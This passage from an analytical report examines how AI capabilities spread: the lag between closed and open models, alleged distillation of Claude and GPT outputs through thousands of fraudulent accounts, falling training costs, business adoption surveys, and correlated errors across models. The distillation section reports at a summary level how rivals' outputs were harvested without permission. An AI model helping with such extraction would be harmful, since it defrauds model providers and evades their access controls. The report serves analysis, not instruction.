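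All the estimates based on public models leave out what developers keep private, so they understate the leader's advantage. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps towards working attacks on a web browser's code engine. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was two months older, completed 57%.

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI found that it had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average had grown slightly from the three months it reported in October 2025, and its latest cyber estimate is back at 6 to 7 months. Mozilla calculates that the task lengths open models can handle double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla advocates for open models, and METR's recent measurements suggest that closed models are improving faster than Mozilla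 calculates. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag today, and the two months in Raschka's data is closer to a best case.

### Distilling a rival's model

Distillation is cheaper than training from scratch because the stronger model, called the teacher, has already worked out good answers. A developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and collects its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely. If y is the teacher's answer to prompt x, training adjusts the student to reduce

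loss = −log p(y | x)

summed over all the pairs, where p is the probability that the student would produce that answer. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable, because the student can then learn the intermediate steps as well as the result. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of their models' raw reasoning from customers.

Developers routinely use the technique on their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models in 2025. The dispute is about developers that use it on a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed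 reported the accusation.

Anthropic made broader claims in September, which The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* relays from Bloomberg. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept them as training data. It put Moonshot's activity at more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. It also accused Alibaba, Zhipu and SenseTime, among others, of extracting data from Claude.

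OpenAI followed on September 30 by accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The company had linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign that began in July, and attributed a core group of them to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The same article cites a report by The Information that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

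The US government has taken the companies' side. On September 8 its cyber defence agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation since at least late 2024. The advisory said this had shortened their development times and cut their costs. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and a pretext for monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported in the state-run Global Times that the ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese models.

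Moonshot has denied that it developed its models through distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials accused the company of copying in connection with Kimi K3, several researchers objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

Two competing companies separately report large groups of linked accounts, so somebody probably collected their models' answers on a large scale. But neither company has released the server logs that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts, and both gain commercially if governments restrict Chinese rivals. It is much less certain how much the collected answers improved the models trained on them. Similarity between two models' answers doesn't prove which model, if either, was trained on the other's.

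Distillation appears to supplement ordinary training rather than replace it, judging by the amount of data involved. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February claim averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis of R1, on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. A model can learn far more from a token of well-chosen reasoning by a strong model than from a token of ordinary web text, so the 32 billion could still matter a great deal. But the student model must already be capable to make good use of them.

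Better defences against distillation could show how much followers depend on it. If distillation accounts for most of their speed, the large fall in harvested data that Anthropic reports should lengthen the lag of models trained from now on. But the effect will be hard to interpret while other models remain easier to query. IBTimes UK relays reporting that Anthropic's tighter security pushed the Chinese developers towards OpenAI.

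### Published methods and staff moves

A developer can reproduce a capability without a rival's outputs if it can learn how the rival trained its model. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024, but did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and published the weights along with a paper describing how it had trained the model.

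The paper's central idea is simple enough to copy. The developer gives the model many mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at long chains of reasoning without anyone writing out examples of good reasoning for it. After the paper came out, other developers knew that the method worked and roughly how to apply it. They still had to find suitable problems, choose many settings and pay for the computing.

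Staff who change employers can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. An engineer who knows that an approach doesn't work can save a new employer months of work without taking any files. Developers pay heavily for such people. Noam Shazeer was one of the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017, the design that nearly all large language models rely on. He left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and in 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring him back. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, weeks after OpenClaw became popular.

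It is hard to tell how much this route matters, because the spread of know-how leaves little evidence. When two developers reach the same capability within weeks of each other, one may have learned from the other's former staff, or both may have read the same papers.

### Falling training costs

Even a developer with no access to a rival's model, methods or staff can benefit from waiting, because better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of this. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets better performance for the same money.

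Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls by a factor r each year. After t years it costs

C(t) = $100 million / rᵗ

After two years, the capability costs about $11 million if the cost falls threefold a year, and $2.8 million if it falls sixfold. Through this access effect, a developer with $10 million to spend could afford the capability after about 25 months in the first case and 15 months in the second.

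The leader also benefits from gains in efficiency. If it spends another $100 million after two years, it can train a model that would have cost $900 million at the start if efficiency triples each year, or $3.6 billion if it grows sixfold each year. Because of this performance effect, a capability can spread to many developers while the gap between them and the leader stays as wide as before. In the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, the largest investor reaches each new capability first and smaller ones reach it later.

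How much each effect matters depends on what people want from a system. In a contest between two trading agents, the better one may win most of the money, so a follower gains little from reaching last year's level. The competitor report, by contrast, is a fixed task. Once an $11 million model can write it well enough, the marketing manager may have no reason to pay for a better one. Some dangerous capabilities also have a fixed threshold. A model that can break into a poorly defended network is still dangerous after the leader has built a better one.

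Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate for better algorithms alone. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level in language modelling had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Chips also get cheaper, and if a dollar bought 35% more computing each year, the cost of reaching that level would fall almost fourfold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that algorithmic progress alone had reached about fourfold a year. Sixfold is therefore possible but towards the upper end of the range.

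These estimates cover only the training run. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 left out earlier research and failed experiments, though many people took it as the price of catching up.

The computing needed for a given capability also seems to fall too slowly to explain, by itself, how closely the followers trail. Epoch AI's data list an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 apparently came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with about one eleventh of the computing. If the computing needed fell threefold a year, a reduction that large would take 27 months, and even at sixfold a year it would take 16.

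Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, so the ratio could be far off. OpenAI may also have used more computing power than it needed, as the first developer to reach a level of capability often does, or Kimi K2.5 may be weaker than its public benchmark scores suggest. If none of this explains the ratio, Moonshot made up more than a year through some combination of its own innovations, other people's published methods and, if the allegations are right, its rivals' outputs.

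## How fast people and firms take up AI agents

Several developers may sell agents that can do the same work, but people and firms still have to start using them. Uptake has four stages: access, first use, deeper use and reorganised work. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from people measuring different stages.

### From access to reorganised work

Access means a person could delegate a task. The marketing manager at the bicycle-light firm has access once she or the firm has an account and the agent can open the files it needs. First use means she has given the agent at least one real task. Depth of use is how much of her work she delegates, which depends on how many tasks she hands over, how long they would take a person, and how many agents she runs at once.

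A firm reorganises work when it changes jobs and procedures because of what agents can do. If an agent writes the Friday competitor report and everything else stays the same, the firm has only replaced one step. It could instead have agents check rivals' prices every night, let sales staff adjust the firm's own prices each morning within limits the manager sets, and stop producing the report.

The stages don't always come in this order. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra questions that the US Census Bureau put to a representative sample of businesses between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. But workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, so some staff had started before their employer formally adopted it.

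### The S-curve

In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, a new kind of seed that American farmers had begun to plant in the 1930s. In each state, its share of corn land followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Iowa went from 10% to 90% in about four years, while southern states started later and took longer. Griliches found that farmers switched faster where the new seed was more profitable.

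Edwin Mansfield found a similar pattern among firms in 1961, when he examined how twelve innovations spread among large companies in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time it took for half the companies to adopt an innovation ranged from about one year to 15 and averaged nearly eight. Adoption was faster when the innovation was more profitable and needed less investment. Mansfield thought that each adopter made the decision less risky for the next, because competitors could learn from its experience. He later showed that railways replaced steam locomotives with diesel ones gradually after buying their first, so a survey that records only the first purchase would miss most of the replacement.

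The marketing scholar Frank Bass put the role of imitation into an equation in 1969. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The term 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt. The constant p is the rate at which they do so independently, for example after seeing an advertisement, and q measures how strongly existing adopters influence them. Starting from no adopters, the solution is

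F(t) = (1 − e^−(p+q)t) / (1 + (q/p)e^−(p+q)t)

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 a year, about 2% of eventual adopters start in the first year, 25% have adopted after five years, and 76% after ten. At five years, the influence of existing adopters (qF, or about 0.10) is five times as strong as p. New adoption peaks at ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is just over seven years, and then slows because fewer people are left to persuade.

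This model is hard to use for forecasts because F is a share of *eventual* adopters, and nobody knows early on how many there will be. Suppose that only half of all firms will ever adopt, but that p is 0.04 and q is 0.42. After three years, 10.3% of all firms have adopted, compared with 10.7% on the original curve, a difference too small for most surveys to detect. After ten years, the figures are 45% and 76%.

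The maximum level of adoption may also change. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) criticize the standard models for treating each technology's spread as largely independent, when AI systems, chips and software develop together. In their model, a technology's potential market grows as related technologies improve. This seems right for agents, since a firm that had no use for an agent that could work for ten minutes may want one that can work for a day.

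### Firms that decide for themselves

Adoption can also follow an S-curve when firms don't imitate each other. In the rival account, which economists call the threshold model, each firm adopts when its gain exceeds its cost. The economic historian Paul David used this idea to explain when American farmers bought mechanical reapers in the 1850s. A reaper paid for itself only on a farm with enough grain to cut. David calculated that as farm wages rose relative to the price of the machine, the minimum fell from about 46 acres of grain to about 35, so many more farms had enough.

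Suppose firms' yearly gains from an agent follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the typical firm gaining $20,000 and about two-thirds of firms gaining between $5,000 and $80,000. If an agent costs $160,000 a year at first, only about 7% of firms will adopt it. If the cost then halves every year, the share rises to 16%, 31%, 50%, 69%, 84% and 93% over the next six years. Adoption follows an S-curve even if firms know nothing about one another.

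If adoption depends mostly on imitation, developers can speed it up by publicising successful customers. If it depends mostly on thresholds, developers need to make agents cheaper or better, and an improvement should affect old and new customers at about the same time.

Payment data give some support to the threshold account. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments for AI services by 4.6 million small businesses from 2019 to 2025. It took 77 months for 10% of the businesses that first appeared in the data in 2019 to pay for AI, and six months for 10% of those that first appeared in 2025. JPMorganChase describes the newest group as almost 13 times faster, but old and new businesses apparently began paying for AI at about the same time. If we count from January of each group's first year, all seven groups reached 10% between December 2024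 and July 2025. The true dates are somewhat later because businesses joined throughout each year.

One possible reason is price. Businesses that first paid for AI in 2019 or 2021 typically started at about $50 a month, compared with about $20 for those that started in 2024. The products had also become much more useful. But news about ChatGPT also reached old and new businesses at the same time, so the data don't rule out imitation. The data also exclude free tools and count any AI service, including marketing software that isn't an agent.

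Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found a similar pattern in the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations. Use accelerated in early 2026 among customers who had joined at quite different times, which suggests that growth did not depend mainly on how long a customer had been learning to use the product.

The cost in the threshold model includes much more than the subscription. It also includes "co-invention", the work a firm does to turn a general technology into something useful for its own business, which Castellacci (2026) discusses in *From the firm- to the application-level*. In 2025, for example, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG adapted an assistant that the business software company SAP sells to anyone. KPMG's staff had to work out which of three million documents from earlier projects were worth giving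 to the assistant.

Co-invention takes more effort when the use is complex or unusual. The same agent can therefore spread quickly for one task and slowly for another, even within one company. The bicycle-light firm can let an agent draft the competitor report this week but may spend a year deciding whether to let an agent change prices. Castellacci argues that researchers should count individual uses of AI rather than firms, because a firm can have many uses at once.

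### How many firms use AI

The broadest regular evidence comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which divides 1.2 million businesses into groups and surveys one group every two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, charts more recent results from the same survey. The share rose from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% between September 21 and October 4, 2026.

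This is a rise of about eight percentage points a year, roughly as fast as the first Bass curve above rises when a fifth to a quarter of firms have adopted. If businesses keep following that curve, half of them would use AI by early 2029, but less than a year of comparable data is too little to tell whether they will. The survey also covers any kind of AI, so the share of businesses that delegate work to agents must be smaller.

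Rewording a survey question can change reported AI use as much as a year of growth does. Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions". Castellacci cites a comparison in which 7% of US firms answered yes to the narrow question and 17% to the broad one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, shows that the new wording raised reported use in manufacturing by 7.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. The narrow question might miss an office worker at a car-parts factory who uses a chatbot to write emails, because this does not obviously help to produce car parts.

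Results also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), a programmer, averaged six recent rounds of the Census survey in the blog post *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. When Bonney and colleagues weighted survey answers by employment, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

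Allen also compares the Census survey with two others from November 2025. In one, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed executives, whose answers imply that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen treats this as an upper limit on access, since many people at those firms may have no AI tool of their own. Executives may also overstate their firms' use because they feel pressure to show they are becoming more efficient. In the other survey, which asked individuals, 41% of workers had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

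Other studies cover narrower groups. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, apparently using data from Ramp, which provides business payment cards. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's small-business training programme, who are probably more ambitious than the average owner.

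Two surveys asked specifically about agents. PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology* covers large American companies. Between April and June 2026, Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives who worked on agents at organisations that were at least piloting them.

| Source | Group | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | US organisations already piloting agents | Several coordinated agents in use at scale | 15% |
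| Kent Applied, from Census data | All US businesses with employees | Any AI | 24.6% |
| St. Louis Fed | Businesses, apparently Ramp customers | Paying for any AI product | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Any active use of AI | 69% |
| The Tribune, from Goldman Sachs | Graduates of a small-business programme | Any AI | 86% |
| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Any use of agents | 89% |

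The highest and lowest figures, both about agents, are consistent. PYMNTS counts any company that uses agents, but only 20% of companies would let an agent complete tasks with approval or act by itself, and 78% would limit agents to reading company directories. An agent that can only look things up does little delegated work, so 20% is a better estimate of how many large companies are ready to delegate.

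Deloitte's 15% includes only organisations that have many agents working together across the business. Another 43% were expanding their use of agents across functions, and 42% were testing a few or had a few in use. Deloitte excluded organisations that had not started, so the 15% is not a share of all firms. If a quarter of firms were piloting agents and resembled Deloitte's sample, fewer than 4% of all firms would have many agents working together.

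PYMNTS's surveys can also be very small. Its *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) reported that agent use at large services firms rose from 4.3% to 25% between August and November 2025. But the November survey had only 60 respondents across several sectors, so 25% of the services group may be about five people. One person in a group of 23 would produce the starting figure of 4.3%. PYMNTS also used a sample of 60 for its August 2026 report on AI at large companies.

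The Goldman Sachs survey asked the same owners about several stages of adoption. It found that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 86% of the owners who use AI rely on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while 18% use agents. So about 15% of all the owners surveyed use agents.

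### How much work users delegate

Few surveys measure depth of use well, because people don't remember exactly how they used a tool last month. Of the firms using AI in the Census supplement, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

AI developers have more detailed records. Johnston and colleagues report, from OpenAI data up to June 11, 2026, that under 1% of users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with organisational accounts and nearly all OpenAI staff. These are percentages of people who already used ChatGPT or Codex, so the shares of the whole population are lower.

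The people who do use Codex use it heavily. It produced 16.5% of the combined ChatGPT and Codex output tokens on personal accounts, 63.3% on organisational accounts and 99.8% at OpenAI. On personal accounts, the average Codex user therefore generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. But an agent also produces many tokens in the intermediate steps of a task, so Codex didn't necessarily do 20 times as much useful work.

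Codex users are also delegating longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person, using a small sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. In December 2025, 2.1% of active Codex users in the sample made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. These figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

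In the week before June 11, about two-thirds of organisational Codex users outside OpenAI never had two tasks running at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users never did, and 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point. The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, the total was recently about 71 hours a day, which is only possible with several agents running in parallel.

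OpenAI also shows how fast depth of use can increase once a company pushes for it. In January 2026, more than half of its engineers' AI use already went through Codex, while its legal and recruiting staff barely used it. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of the legal and recruiting departments' AI output, and within another month about 75%. But OpenAI had advantages that a law firm lacks, since it ran training sessions, put no limit on staff usage, and employs the people who build Codex.

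Much of the growth among ordinary corporate customers also comes from existing customers using AI more. Chatterji and colleagues found that the output of ChatGPT Enterprise rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and almost fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025. Total output therefore grew by six times its June 2025 level, and those organisations contributed nearly three of the six, or about half of the growth. A survey of whether they used AI would have recorded no change among them.

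Output here again means tokens, and nearly all of it came from ordinary chat rather than Codex, so the sevenfold rise is weak evidence about delegation. By June, however, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that agents had overtaken chat among its corporate customers, with Codex producing 64% of their combined output.

These customers differ greatly in how much they use AI. Each month, OpenAI ranks them by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The top firms produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June. Each week, 21% of active users at the top firms use plugins, which connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. OpenAI points out that both groups can use the same models, so model access can't explain the gap.

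The rise from 2.6 to 8.3 probably overstates how fast the gap in useful work is growing. When a firm moves from chat to agents, its token count rises steeply even if its staff do only somewhat more work. OpenAI also re-ranks the firms each month, so the top group in June may include few of the firms that led in January. Use at typical firms also grew between 1.9-fold and 2.8-fold over the past year, depending on the industry.

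Some of the fastest growth figures reflect a very low starting point. At OpenAI's corporate customers, the number of weekly Codex users in legal roles grew 108-fold after February, compared with fivefold for engineers. But the average user in a legal role in Johnston and colleagues' data produced only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex.

OpenAI is measuring its own product in all of these studies. Its records are more accurate than people's memories, but they don't cover what customers do with Claude or other systems, so a firm that switches from Claude Code to Codex looks like new growth. OpenAI also benefits if customers worry about falling behind, and it offers them a personalised comparison with the leading firms. Outside researchers can't check the underlying data, although two of the studies had university co-authors, some of whom OpenAI paid as contractors.

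Larger companies are more likely to adopt AI but don't necessarily use it more intensively. Among American public companies, Chatterji and colleagues found median revenue of about $2.3 billion for ChatGPT Enterprise customers and $210 million for companies that weren't customers. Among the customers, companies with more employees used it less per employee. Both accounts of adoption can explain this. A large company needs only one department that could benefit before it buys a subscription, and use then has to spread to everyone else.

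### Years or decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Even if methods improve very quickly, the pace at which organisations and institutions can change limits adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor are also wary of headline adoption figures. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

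The comparison with electricity comes partly from Paul David, who also studied the history of the reaper. Johnston and colleagues recount that factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else where it was. They gained much more when they later put small motors around the factory and rearranged the work, but this required redesigning whole plants and took decades.

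People who expect faster change argue that software needs no new buildings. JPMorganChase contrasts cheap online subscriptions with the computers and internet contracts that businesses once had to buy. Johnston and colleagues suggest that firms can try new ways of using agents at relatively low cost, so successful methods may spread faster than they did with electricity.

Agents can also help install themselves. *Enterprise signals* includes a prompt for getting the agent to explain plugins, show the user how to connect their tools and suggest a practical use. A capable agent could go further and write the software that connects it to the bicycle-light firm's sales records. This would lower the cost of adoption, which each firm weighs against its gain.

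Instant delivery gives people access to a new model but doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. The share rose to 7% after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason. Most people had ignored a better model for months, and many began using it within days because they no longer had to choose it. An update can sometimes change how people use a chatbot this quickly, but it can't reorganize the work of a customer's accounts department.

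Far fewer firms seem to have reorganised their work around AI than have started using it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score, from 1 to 5, the passages about AI in the annual reports of America's largest listed companies. In 2025, 11% of the companies had deeply integrated AI into their business processes, and another 10% were using it in production and explicitly expected financial results. Together, these groups made up 21% of the companies, up from 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of the deeply integrated group were technology companies. The remaining companies in that group numbered roughly 18, or about 4% of the non-technology companies in the index.

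Companies have a good reason not to exaggerate in these reports, because misleading investors is illegal. But they may not describe every internal change, so the figures could be too low. On the other hand, the top score also reflects how important AI is to a company's strategy, which favours companies that sell AI products over those that have only reorganised their offices around AI. The reports predate most of the growth in agents during 2026.

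Yu and colleagues give several reasons for slow adoption. An AI system has to be accurate enough for the whole process, not only for some of its tasks. Firms need new skills and management practices, and their performance may fall before it improves. Firms may also be right to wait. Yu and colleagues cite work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which society gradually learns whether a new technology could cause a disaster. If damage would be hard to undo, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up if no accident occurs. A faster-improving technology can call for more caution, because more of the economy would depend on it when something went wrong.

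Deloitte's respondents named similar obstacles. Among those trying to expand their use of agents, 72% cited the lack of unified, accessible data, 70% an inability to trust and govern agents, and 67% the cost and complexity of integration. Agents may soon do much of the work of connecting systems and tidying data. It is less clear how they could solve the trust problem, since a manager who doubts an agent's work has little reason to believe it when it says the work is sound.

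For now, many organisations add agents to existing procedures, which Deloitte calls "layering". An AI architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesign was too expensive, because only layering could show a return within three to six months. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that Virgin Atlantic's product teams use an agent to do weeks of research on competitors in hours. This is deep use, but it may still be layering, because the airline may make its decisions in the same way as before.

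Among Deloitte's respondents, 31% expect agents to lead their organisations to rebuild at least half of their processes within two years, and 74% expect this within four. If they are right, "decades" is much too slow an estimate for the firms that started first. But the respondents' job is to introduce agents, and only about one in five said their organisation's processes were ready for agents.

Businesses have recently been good at predicting their AI use a few months ahead. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans in the Census survey with their AI use six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, they had expected the share to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. Starting to use a product within six months is much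 easier to plan than rebuilding half a company within four years, so this record shouldn't give us much confidence in the longer forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is strongest when it concerns how firms reorganise work. The evidence for fast adoption is mostly about access and first use, plus heavy use at a few unusual firms such as OpenAI. Both sides could therefore be right, since agents may reach most office workers within a few years while most firms take a decade or more to reorganise around them. A transition of several decades looks less likely if agents keep getting better at installing and adapting agents, but few firms outside the technology industry have yet shown that this is enough to speed up reorganisation.

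The multiplicity thesis doesn't require firms to reorganise their work. A firm becomes another stakeholder as soon as it delegates anything to an agent, even one report a week. The number of stakeholders can therefore grow quickly while a small group of heavy users still does most of the delegating.

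## Why the resulting systems resemble one another

A flaw in a base model reaches every product built on it, so a thousand agents built on one model make mostly the same errors. If each agent were built on a different model, some would misread prices and others would miss a competitor, but few firms would suffer the same mistake at once.

Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same system, or on systems that make similar errors. The analogy is to a field of identical plants, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan set out the theory in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

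### Counting systems by their errors

Most of the research compares agents' errors, because similar ability is not a concern when buyers want every agent to be able to write a good report.

The usual measure is the correlation of errors, r. It is 0 if knowing that one agent has erred tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if the two always err together. If two agents each misread 10% of prices, the chance that both misread the same price is

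P(both wrong) = 0.01 + 0.09r

This is 1% if their errors are independent, 3.7% if r is 0.3, and 10% if r is 1.

The same quantity tells us how many independent systems a group of similar ones is worth. Suppose n agents each make errors with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and every pair of agents has correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance

Var(average) = (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r)

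The first term in the square brackets comes from each agent's own variance, and the second from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing an agent with another. The average of m fully independent agents would have variance σ²/m. If we set the two variances equal and solve for m, we get the effective number of systems:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a thousand agents and a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective number of agents, m, is about 3.3. Another thousand agents would raise it by less than 0.01, because m cannot exceed 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most studies, reduces the effective number for a thousand agents to 91.

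The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in 1965 for surveys where neighbours tend to give similar answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits Boland and Ladha with the equivalent result for groups that vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same variance to show why adding agents need not make a majority vote more reliable. But the formula only describes how much the average error varies, so two groups with the same r can differ in how often every member fails at once.

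### How alike the errors are

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

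Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because many questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. Even two students who had never met would agree on it more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement, because every model that gives the right answer then appears to make the same error. This could partly explain why more accurate models share more errors. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones.

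In a task closer to office work, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared those ratings with the researchers' own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But if the researchers' ratings were unusual, all the models would seem to make similar errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. Their measure has the form

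κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two independent models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between independence and full agreement. Goel and colleagues refined this by using the probability that each model gave to each option, so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

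Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions accounted for little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to tasks with many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models, and analysed 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two models from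 Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. Answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas.

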